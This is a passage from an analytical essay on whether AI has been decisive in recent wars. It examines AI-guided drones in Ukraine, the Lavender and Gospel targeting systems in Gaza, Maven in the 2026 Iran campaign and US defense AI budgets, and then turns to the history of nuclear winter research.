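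Very few of these drones had AI guidance at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. A rough calculation shows how little they could have contributed. Let f be the share of drones with AI guidance, and use success rates of 75 percent with it and 15 percent without. The share of all hits that come from guided drones is then

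h = 0.75f / (0.75f + 0.15(1 − f))

| Share of drones with AI guidance | Share of all hits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 21 percent |
| 17 percent | About 50 percent |
| 50 percent | 83 percent |

If both kinds of drone attack similar targets in similar conditions, then on these figures drones without AI guidance would have made 97 or 98 of every 100 hits in 2024. Cheap remotely piloted drones had therefore changed the war before AI could have contributed much.

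The share is probably much higher now, since dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone made by one company, The Fourth Law. But total production has grown too. Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and Azhnyuk expects more than 7 million in 2026 (Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*). For AI-guided drones to make half of all hits, about one in six drones would have to be AI-guided, or well over a million a year at the production rate expected for 2026.

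### A cable instead of AI

Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine also protects drones from jamming with fiber-optic cable. The drone unwinds the cable as it flies, and the video and steering commands travel along it as light, which a radio jammer cannot affect. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can aim for a tank's weak point, which the AI guidance often misses.

Unlike AI guidance, the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly. It also doesn't help an inexperienced pilot, who must still steer all the way. But within the cable's reach, it gives a good pilot much of the same benefit without AI. AI guidance therefore adds less to an army that has cable than the comparison with ordinary radio drones suggests.

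AI has a clearer advantage at long range, where no cable can reach. Ukrainian drones that attack targets deep inside Russia must first cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the border. Some find their position without GPS by comparing their camera images with stored satellite images. But even the Lyutyi drone, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, mostly relied on a human operator for its final approach.

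Russia has also adopted the technology. A senior Ukrainian air force officer quoted in VietNamNet's *Nga tích hợp machine visio trên UAV Geran* warned that Russia was fitting jet-powered Geran-4 drones with cameras and software that recognize and follow a target in the last seconds of flight. One jet-powered Geran struck a locomotive in the Odesa region in late September 2026. Fog and darkness can make the cameras less effective, and decoys can undermine attack planning.

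Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it from a captured drone. That may delay Russia, but Russian engineers can still write their own. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems, and found that more than half came from American companies and were mostly ordinary commercial electronics. When both armies can buy the parts, a lead in guidance may not last long.

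### The front line in late 2026

Russia took hundreds of square kilometers of Ukraine a month in 2024 and 2025. From May to November 2026 it took an average of about 10.5 square kilometers a month, according to an AFP analysis carried in Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. It still held about 19 percent of the country, including Crimea and other land it or its allies had controlled before 2022.

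Russia lost slightly more ground than it gained in both September and October. Cole (2026) reported in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, had concluded that Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theater. In November Russia made a net gain of about 20 square kilometers. By ISW's count, given in Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026), Russian troops captured or consolidated 197 square kilometers that month, while Ukraine retook or cleared 214. Ukraine's figure is larger despite Russia's net gain, presumably because it includes places that Russian soldiers had entered but never controlled.

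The Ukrainian military says 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month, more than in any other month of the war. An army's count of enemy losses may be unreliable, but Russia was clearly losing many soldiers to gain very little land.

Horowitz and colleagues give drones much of the credit for the change. By 2026 Ukrainian drones were regularly striking supplies 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front. They also destroyed radar and jamming equipment, which opened the way for more drones. In five days in February, Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometers (78 square miles).

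AI's contribution to this is harder to determine. Drones were already causing most of the casualties in 2025, while Russia was still advancing, so their presence alone cannot explain why the advance stopped. Drone numbers, range and tactics all improved at about the same time as guidance. Russian losses had also been rising, and an exhausted army might have slowed anyway.

The fighting partly supports Fearon's guess that drones would mainly help defenders. Ukrainian troops increasingly advance and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees, when Russian drones are less likely to see them. Russian soldiers also slip between Ukrainian positions, much as Biddle's theory of dispersal and cover would predict. But drones have not made attack impossible. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that one Ukrainian operation had retaken 875 square kilometers and 37 settlements since January, according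 to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026).

Horowitz and colleagues think better drones help Ukraine keep defending itself but may not make a settlement more likely while Vladimir Putin refuses to negotiate. Survival is a large achievement for Ukraine, but it isn't what officials usually mean when they call a technology decisive.

### Lavender and the Gospel

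In Gaza, Israel reportedly used AI to choose targets rather than to steer weapons. Most of what is publicly known comes from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose reporters interviewed anonymous intelligence officers. One system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings and other structures as targets, while another, Lavender, which the outlets revealed in April 2024, proposed people.

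Public accounts of the Gospel cover its output more than its method. The Conversation reported that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". An earlier article in the same publication said that Israeli AI could produce 100 bombing targets a day. Common Dreams puts the output at dozens of structures a day.

Fortune (2024) explains how Lavender reportedly worked. Its developers gave it data about known militants, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many of those characteristics they had. People with high scores went on a list of potential targets, which at one point held as many as 37,000 names. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the list and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families.

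The length of such a list depends on the score officers require. If they lower it, they get more names but usually more mistakes. Training data can also cause mistakes. The data on militants reportedly included some civil defense workers, so a system trained on it may mark people because they live and communicate like rescue workers.

Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's choices were errors. This must mean 10 percent of the 37,000 people it marked, or about 3,700, because wrongly marking 10 percent of Gaza's roughly two million civilians would have put about 200,000 false names on the list. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

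In an extract published in Longreads (2024), one source said that officers reviewing targets often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each one, mostly confirming that the target was a man. At that speed, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five ordinary working weeks. At ten minutes each, it would take about three years. Much of the reported gain in speed therefore came from a decision to check very little, which the army could also have made with a list written by people.

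The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the software's output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) reports that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has formally made the decision.

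The lists did not bring a quick victory. Israel set out to destroy Hamas and free the hostages taken in the October 7, 2023, attack. The officers described Lavender's use early in the war, but the fighting lasted two years, until a ceasefire in October 2025. By then Israel had killed many of Hamas's leaders, but Hamas still existed as an armed group. Negotiated exchanges, rather than rescues, freed most of the hostages who returned alive. Common Dreams reported that the war had killed at least 32,975 Palestinians by the time the Lavender story appeared.

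These results do not show how the war would have gone without the software. Israel might have found fewer militants, or it might have bombed just as much using worse lists. But a shortage of targets was probably not its main problem, because it had plenty of targets early on and still did not achieve its aims. Israel could not use a list of addresses to find fighters in tunnels or settle who will govern Gaza. It is also hard to call Lavender accurate based on its error figure, since nobody has published a comparable figure for lists that human analysts compiled.

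### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 used more advanced software. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. Anthropic's Claude ran inside it. According to press reports summarized by The Decoder, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, and ranked them by importance. It could also recommend weapons, taking into account remaining stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets.

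The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Rudaw reported that Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which makes Maven, said that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent in two weeks.

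Sankar has a product to sell, but his comparison is useful because he concedes that the older method could also produce a thousand targets. On his account, AI mostly saved preparation time and staff. A country that chooses when to start a war can often prepare its first day months ahead, so these savings matter more once the war has begun and the enemy starts to move.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days to April 8, or about 340 a day, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Rudaw also relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with its language models, could process 5,000 targets a day. If both numbers are roughly right, American forces struck only about 7 percent as many targets as the software could process. Aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets must then have limited the pace for most of the campaign,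 as one would expect from the earlier calculation about faster decisions.

Reporters documented damage to civilian buildings, and critics blamed overreliance on AI. The White House said every target was legitimate. A count of targets cannot settle this dispute, because it includes any mistaken ones.

Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War* (2026) quotes Sankar's prediction that people would remember Iran as the first large operation "really driven" by AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, presents AI targeting as the result of almost ten years of gradual modernization. The two descriptions are compatible, but RUSI's is a better guide to what changed, because American forces already had the aircraft, satellites and missiles, and the software helped them use these faster.

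### Limited technology or early technology

The evidence from these wars fits well with the view that AI made forces faster and, in Ukraine, more accurate, but did not decide the outcome. In each campaign AI improved one step, such as the last 500 meters of a flight or writing a target list, but other constraints then limited the force. In Ukraine, soldiers still had to take and hold ground, and in Gaza, Israel's aims depended on more than killing the people on a list.

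Others argue, also reasonably, that these early systems are weak evidence about later ones. The computers on Ukrainian drones run small models on cheap chips, far from frontier AI. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukraine had tested swarms only in small experiments and that none of its drones could yet reliably complete a mission alone. Zelensky has warned that AI could begin to lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

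People can use this reply to excuse any result, as they can with the claims about future AI that Fearon complained about. It is useful only if its supporters say in advance what they expect to happen and by when.

If AI's gains are limited, the advantage in hit rates should shrink as the enemy adds decoys, smoke and guns that shoot down drones, and fits the same guidance to its own drones. If present systems are immature, the advantage should survive these responses and grow with each generation. An army could test which reading is right by randomly assigning drones guided by radio, cable or AI to crews on the same stretch of front, then counting every launch rather than only the flights that reached a target. It would need to repeat the test every few months, since a result from before the enemy adapted would be a poor guide to the next year.

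The number of drones one person can direct would be even more informative. As long as each attack needs its own pilot, AI mainly makes that pilot more effective. If one person could direct the kind of swarm described earlier, Ukraine's experience so far would be a poor guide to what the swarm could do.

To assess targeting software, investigators would need the military's own records of how long each step took, how many proposed targets a later check found to be wrong, and how often strikes were delayed by a lack of targets rather than a lack of aircraft. Better software could still change a campaign a great deal if targets were usually in short supply. The figures from Iran suggest that aircraft were the usual constraint, in which case even perfect software would add little until the air force had more aircraft and bombs.

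## What defense budgets show

Budgets are a useful check on how strongly a government believes AI is decisive, because funding AI, unlike calling it decisive, leaves less money for ships and fighters. Until recently, the Pentagon reported spending very little on AI. It requested a very large increase for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, but had not received the increase by early December.

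### The American figures

The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2025, consistent with its plan for 2024 (Defense News, 2024). For fiscal 2026, the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) gives $13.4 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems". This is a different category, which includes drones that a pilot steers by radio, so the two figures don't show that AI spending rose sevenfold. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives separate figures for autonomous systems and AI, but the AI figure also includes "joint command and control", the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services.

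The table compares these amounts with those for the F-35, a crewed stealth fighter, and for nuclear forces. The shares are of the Pentagon's total budget for the year.

| Fiscal year | Category | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI (planned) | $1.8 billion | 0.2 percent |
| 2025 | AI (requested) | $1.8 billion | 0.2 percent |
| 2026 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems (requested) | $13.4 billion | 1.4 percent |
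| 2026 | F-35 (enacted) | $13.2 billion | 1.3 percent |
| 2027 | AI and joint command and control (requested) | $58.5 billion | 4.0 percent |
| 2027 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems (requested) | $54.0 billion | 3.7 percent |
| 2027 | F-35 (requested) | $21.4 billion | 1.5 percent |
| 2027 | Nuclear forces (requested) | $71.4 billion | 4.9 percent |

In 2025 the Pentagon wanted to spend about a seventh as much on AI as it spent on the F-35 in 2026. For 2027 it requested almost three times as much for AI and joint command as for the F-35.

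Nuclear weapons come closest to being decisive, yet they would take less than 5 percent of the budget. A small share therefore does not prove that officials consider a weapon unimportant.

Most of the increase the Pentagon requested for 2027 was one-time money, including $46 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and data centers. Without the AI Arsenal, AI and joint command would get $12.5 billion, about four times the $3.2 billion the Pentagon requested for them in 2025. Autonomous systems would get $14.8 billion without their one-time money, or 1.3 percent of the regular annual budget, almost the same share as the year before.

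### What Congress did

The Pentagon requested $350 billion in one-time money, including the $46 billion for AI computing and $53.6 billion for a program called Drone Dominance. Republicans could have passed the request through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

The House Appropriations Committee called this approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The committee's own bill gave $1 billion to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office in charge of the drone program. Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY ‘27 Defense Bill* reports that Senator Mitch McConnell, a senior Republican, thought it "safe to conclude" that no such reconciliation bill would pass.

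In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into its regular bill. Most of it went to munitions, leaving too little to fund the AI computing request in full. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republican majority, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group. The F-35 gets $14 billion, including money for 25 additional aircraft.

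Neither bill had become law by early December. According to Hadley's *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (2026), a stopgap law froze spending levels until December 11. The White House was already preparing for another stopgap, to last until March 31, by which time Democrats will control Congress. The White House asked for exceptions for projects that could not wait. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, mentions missile defense, submarines, munitions and a new battleship among these projects, but no AI program.

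Congress had not dismissed AI, however. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drone technology among the areas that need more money, and argues that progress depends on steady annual increases rather than "one-time infusions of cash alone". The committee objects to the Pentagon's proposed method of funding at least as much as to its planned purchases.

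### Why the figures are soft

In 2024 the Pentagon's comptroller, Mike McCord, said a detailed breakdown of AI spending was hard to produce because AI was part of "so many things." When DefenseScoop (2024) asked which programs were in the $1.8 billion AI request, officials could not immediately list them.

If a company writes software that helps a missile recognize its target, the cost may appear in the budget only as part of the missile. Such hidden spending could easily exceed the official figure. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) puts equipment and research at about 40 percent of the 2024 budget. If AI made up 1 percent of that equipment and research spending, it would exceed $3 billion.

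The figures for autonomy have the opposite problem, because they include a great deal that is not AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the Drone Dominance money as follows:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles | $16.9 billion |
| Defenses against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying drone forces under attack, including leased sites and containers | $13.5 billion |
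| Software and controls that let machines work together | $4.5 billion |
| Training, staff and exercises | $4.3 billion |

Only the $4.5 billion is clearly for autonomy, though some of the drones will presumably use AI too. The Pentagon wants slightly more, $5 billion, to develop a single crewed fighter, the F-47.

Secrecy also obscures what some of the money is for. The same request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which the Pentagon describes in one unclassified sentence as money to speed up "disruptive capabilities".

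Definitions also change from year to year. The Autonomous Warfare Group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for it in 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this might be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure combines "all unmanned efforts", from buying drones to training crews. Funding for the broader category of autonomous and remotely operated systems grew about fourfold, which is probably closer to the real change in the Pentagon's planned spending.

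Even within the 2027 budget overview, the figures are inconsistent. On one page, $20.6 billion is the total for defenses against drones, including the $14.4 billion in the table above. On another, $20.6 billion is in addition to Drone Dominance and also pays for attack drones and an uncrewed tanker aircraft.

In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects. The Pentagon had identified at least 685 by April 2021, but the list was unfinished and left out classified work. The count also doesn't measure the projects' size, since a small experiment and a large targeting system each count as one.

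### China and Ukraine

China publishes much less about its military spending. The best-known estimate of its spending on military AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which in 2021 studied nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned arms companies awarded in 2020. The center estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a little under 1 percent of China's official defense budget.

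That is close to the Pentagon's $1.8 billion, but the two figures measure different things. The Georgetown researchers counted contracts for AI-related equipment, including autonomous vehicles, whereas the Pentagon added up its own programs using a definition it could not readily explain. The Georgetown estimate also covers only public contracts and predates the large language models that armies now use. It is reasonable evidence that China was not vastly outspending the United States on military AI in 2020, but poor evidence of how their spending compares in 2026.

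Useful military AI can cost little. Ukraine was expected to build 7 million small drones in 2026, and fitting each one with the $50 to $100 guidance module described earlier would cost between $350 million and $700 million. That is about what the United States budgets for two or three F-35s, because its 2027 request works out at about $250 million per aircraft bought, including development and upgrades.

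### Why the money lags behind the words

A cynical explanation is that officials do not mean what they say about AI. One way to test this is to look at what they would cut to pay for it. In its 2027 budget proposal, the Pentagon did cut some crewed aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the E-7A radar plane and the Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. But the Pentagon expected to save only $2.5 billion by ending failing programs, such as a new frigate, and trimming older equipment. It also raised its F-35 order from 47 aircraft to 85. Because its budget was supposed to grow by 44 percent, it had little need to choose between AI and other weapons.

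The Pentagon also gave up little by requesting AI money in a bill that might never pass. But it put around half of its F-35 request and most of its munitions request in the same bill, so this is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. The F-35 had stronger support in Congress, however, and House appropriators also restored money for the E-7 and for Army aviation. An established aircraft with an existing factory has more workers and members of Congress to defend it than a proposed data center does.

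The Pentagon requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2025, more than eight years after Robert Work had put AI at the center of its plans. Slow procurement cannot explain why the request was so small, though it does explain some of the delay between a request and a working system. Congress approved a first package of one-time defense money in 2025, and almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The Senate committee also complained of the "lagging pace" at which the armed forces buy new technology.

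Low cost explains the small early figures better. Private companies pay to develop frontier AI and sell the Pentagon access to it. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, less than the average cost of an F-35 as calculated above, and its model became part of the targeting system used against Iran. For 2027 the Pentagon wanted only $2.2 billion for its own advanced AI research, and it was cutting some general research that it expected businesses to fund.

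If useful AI is cheap, the Pentagon could consider it extremely important and still spend little on it, so a small budget is weak evidence of how much the Pentagon values it. But low prices have become a less complete explanation for small budgets, because running AI throughout a large military takes a lot of computing power. The Pentagon now calls buying separate clusters of chips "fiscally unsustainable" and wants to own the infrastructure.

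The remaining explanation is that officials expect AI to be decisive later, so they buy ordinary weapons for the wars they might fight sooner. The $46 billion request fits this well, since the data centers would support future uses of AI as well as present ones. The rest of the budget fits less well. Hegseth expects AI to redefine war within a decade, yet his department wants more F-35s, which will fly for decades, and is paying for early work on a new class of battleship. He could reply that these are insurance in case AI is less decisive than he expects, but buying that much insurance would mean he thinks that outcome quite possible.

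The latest budgets best support a combination of the last two explanations. AI cost the Pentagon little while companies paid for most of the research, and the request for computing suggests that officials expect much more from it. But they do not yet seem confident enough to give up the weapons they already have. For step 3 of the original argument, the budgets are therefore much better evidence of "very great military value" than of "decisive" value.

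The gap between rhetoric and spending has narrowed mainly in the Pentagon's requests. In the bills before Congress, the House committee would give the Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion, while the Senate committee would add $3 billion. Either amount is several times what the group received in 2026 but a small fraction of the $54 billion the Pentagon requested.

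## Nuclear winter and weapons that harm their user

In 1983 scientists warned that a large nuclear attack could ruin the attacker's own harvests, even if the enemy never fired back. Smoke from burning cities would cause a long period of cold and darkness, which they called nuclear winter. Governments have had more than forty years to respond, so the case is a good test of whether knowing that a weapon endangers its user changes how armed forces value it.

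### From burning cities to failed harvests

The theory is a chain of events, which the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces in detail:

1. **Fire.** The flash of a nuclear explosion can ignite things kilometers away. The blast then starts more fires, for instance by breaking gas lines.
2. **Firestorm.** If there is enough to burn, the separate fires merge, and a strong column of hot air carries black soot upward.
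3. **Lofting.** Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so it keeps rising. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, and soot can stay there for years.
4. **Darkness and cold.** Winds spread the soot around the hemisphere. Less sunlight reaches the ground, and the land cools within days, while the oceans cool more slowly.
5. **Crop failure.** Growing seasons shorten, less rain falls, and frosts kill crops in summer. Countries stop exporting grain, so people far from the war go hungry.

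The smoke's optical depth, τ, measures how much it dims the sun. The share of direct sunlight that passes through is e^(−τ), which is 37 percent at an optical depth of 1, 14 percent at 2 and 2 percent at 4. Once the smoke is thick, adding more makes little difference because hardly any light is left to block, so a fairly small war could darken the sky almost as much as a huge one.

### The 1983 forecast

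The idea arose partly by accident. A Swedish journal had asked the chemist Paul Crutzen for an article on how nuclear war would affect the ozone layer, and in 1982 he and John Birks added a calculation of the smoke from fires. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then estimated what the smoke would do to the climate. According to Physics Today, they had studied similar problems, such as volcanic eruptions and dust storms on Mars. They published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983, and people often call the study TTAPS, after their initials.

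*Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) describes five of the several dozen possible wars that had been modeled. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, about 80 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

| War | Total yield (megatons) | Explosions | Share of yield on cities or industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: cities and military targets | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20 percent |
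| Military targets only | 3,000 | 2,250 | None |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | 100 percent |
| Military targets only, pessimistic assumptions | 5,000 | 700 | None |
| Cities and military targets, pessimistic assumptions | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15 percent |

In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, daylight fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures reached −15 to −25°C. *Climate and Smoke*, a later review by Turco, Toon and colleagues, put the 1983 forecasts at an average cooling of 10 to 25°C over land and 30 to 35°C deep inside continents.

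The most surprising result was that the attack on cities alone produced months of freezing temperatures with less than 1 percent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, because cities contain so much fuel. Sagan also explained why hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests had not cooled the planet. Governments had spread the tests over many years and held them in places such as deserts and coral atolls, where they started no large fires.

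The forecast depended on how much smoke a war would make, which is roughly

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of that fuel that becomes smoke

For its baseline war, the TTAPS paper assumed that 12,000 square kilometers of inner cities would burn, with 100 kilograms of fuel per square meter and 1.1 percent of it turning into smoke. That gives 13 million metric tons of smoke. The suburbs would add about 124 million tons, from 230,000 square kilometers with 15 kilograms of fuel per square meter and 3.6 percent of it turning into smoke. The total of 137 million tons is above the 100 million at which Sagan thought severe effects would begin. But if the area burned, the fuel per square meter and the percentage turning into smoke were all half as large, the total would be only 17 million tons.

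Sagan translated this threshold into very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the two superpowers had almost 50,000. He calculated that a convincing first strike on the other side's land-based forces would take at least 2,200 warheads, so it would probably cross the threshold. Such an attack would be "tantamount to national suicide" even if the victim did not retaliate. He wanted both countries to cut their arsenals until they could no longer cause the catastrophe.

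### The dispute over smoke

The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds to move the smoke sideways or oceans to warm the coasts. Sagan expected a better model to reduce the estimated cooling by about 30 percent.

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model and found a larger reduction. In a 1986 article in *Foreign Affairs*, they described summer temperatures falling by about 10 to 15°C over northern land, for weeks rather than months, and much less in winter. They thought this was closer to a nuclear "fall" than a nuclear winter, and that human extinction was extremely unlikely, but they still expected the climate effects to do great harm. Agronomists had told Sagan that a drop of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and corn, so the milder forecast could still mean famine.

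Little new work appeared for about two decades after the Cold War ended. In 2007 Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others modeled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed the war would put about 5 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, far less than the old threshold. But soot rises higher and stays aloft for years in newer models, and the team found that even this amount would cool the world by more than 1°C. The Tambora eruption of 1815 had a similar effect, and Europe and North America had hard frosts in 1816, the "year without a summer".

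Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated deaths from the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They fed the climate results into models of crops and fisheries and assumed that countries would stop trading food. They estimated that more than 2 billion people might die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures depend on how people would respond as well as on the climate. People might slaughter livestock and eat the grain meant for feed, or governments might fail to distribute the food they had.

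In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged an earlier step in the chain. They simulated the fires from the same 100 bombs and found that most of the soot stayed too low to affect the global climate for long. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated target was based on a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city. The two groups mainly disagree about how much fuel a city contains and how high its smoke would rise. Researchers could narrow the first disagreement by surveying real cities.

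Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university researchers mostly predict severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from a larger nuclear program, mostly doubt it. An important exception is an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads, which the Livermore weapons laboratory finished in August 1983. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports that the study predicted a cooling of up to 30°C over land, in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Even Edward Teller, Livermore's founder and Sagan's fiercest critic, wrote that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter.

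The National Academies reviewed the research in 2025 at Congress's request, but did no modeling and did not say which side was right. They found that uncertainty builds up at every step and is especially large for the fires and society's response. They also thought many older studies had assumed far too many warheads for today's arsenals, and suggested new scenarios with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. According to Ross, most researchers agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world, but disagree about whether that much would get there. Serious cooling therefore seems likely after a war that burns hundreds of cities, but much less certain after a regional one.

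### The Pentagon's report to Congress

Congress ordered the Defense Department to report on nuclear winter by March 1985. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defense Secretary Weinberger (1985) accepted the basic mechanism but said nobody could predict, "even in gross terms", how cold it would get or for how long.

His best evidence was a study of fires outside cities, which examined 3,500 hypothetical targets individually. It found 30 times less smoke than TTAPS had assumed for July and almost 300 times less for January. This was a serious correction to one part of the forecast, but the 137 million tons calculated above come entirely from cities and suburbs. The baseline war would therefore exceed Sagan's threshold even without any forest fires.

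Weinberger concluded that American policy on deterrence, arms control and missile defense was "fundamentally sound". He also used the danger of nuclear winter to argue for programs the administration already wanted. More accurate missiles, he said, could carry smaller warheads and start fewer fires, and President Reagan's planned missile defense would stop warheads from exploding. Weinberger added that the United States did not target civilian populations. Sagan had already pointed out that many military and industrial targets, such as refineries and railways, are in or near cities, so cities would burn even if no one meant to attack the people living there.

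Weinberger had a better argument about deterrence, in reply to people who thought the United States could relax because fear of nuclear winter would stop a Soviet attack. He said this would work only if Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter, and nobody in Washington could be sure they did. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist from Los Alamos, made a similar point to the National Academies committee in 2023, when he said that other nations were less "science-driven" than the United States. Ross thinks the history contradicts Dubey, because Mikhail Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than Reagan's government did. China was also the only nuclear-armed state to vote for a new UN study of nuclear war, due in 2027, while the United States abstained.

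But Weinberger's point applies only to preventing a Soviet attack. If Sagan was right, a large American first strike would harm the United States regardless of what Soviet leaders believed, and Weinberger did not address this.

Dismissal of the science does not fully explain why officials kept their policy. The National Security Archive's *Nuclear Winter* (2022) describes a February 1984 briefing in which the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's own experts on nuclear effects, used the phrase "atmospheric trauma". In 1988 several government agencies jointly projected severe disruption of food supplies.

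A consulting firm hired by the same agency studied what this might mean for policy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the firm warned that evacuating people to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival. But the civil defense agency told Weinberger that changing its plans would be impractical until scientists knew more.

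The Pentagon spent $400,000 on climate research in 1983 and planned to spend $2.5 million in 1986, out of a budget of more than $250 billion. That could pay for better models but hardly for rethinking how to plan a nuclear war. Ross writes that the department's assessments have continued to cover only effects that matter in battle, such as blast and local fallout. If so, four decades of research have changed military planning very little.

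### Reagan, Gorbachev and the Soviet research

Reagan was less dismissive than his defense secretary. He called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", and in a February 1985 interview with the New York Times he brought up the year without a summer and asked what a nuclear war would do if one volcano could do that. He already hated nuclear weapons, and before TTAPS appeared he had announced a plan for missile defenses that he hoped would make them obsolete. The theory gave him another reason for that plan.

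In 1983 the Soviet scientists Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov also simulated nuclear winter, using a three-dimensional model, and found that temperatures might fall by 15 to more than 40°C over much of the world. Sagan called their work independent confirmation. Weinberger replied that the Soviet scientists had borrowed an obsolete American model and other people's worst-case estimates of smoke, and that Soviet science on this subject was hard to tell from propaganda. Each man was partly right, because the Soviet calculation helped to check whether a thick layer of smoke would cool the ground when winds could move it, but could not check whether a war would produce that much smoke.

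In a December 1984 assessment reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, American analysts wrote that the Soviet leaders' private views on this were "not known".

Gorbachev came to power three months later, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In an interview in 2000, he said that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He probably meant it, but he was speaking long after the event and had reason to present himself as someone who had listened to scientists. He had other reasons to fear nuclear war, including the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, which showed him how badly his government coped with the fallout from a single reactor.

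### Why the arsenals shrank

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is now about 12,000. Because the peak came soon after the nuclear winter debate, people sometimes credit the scientists with the decline.

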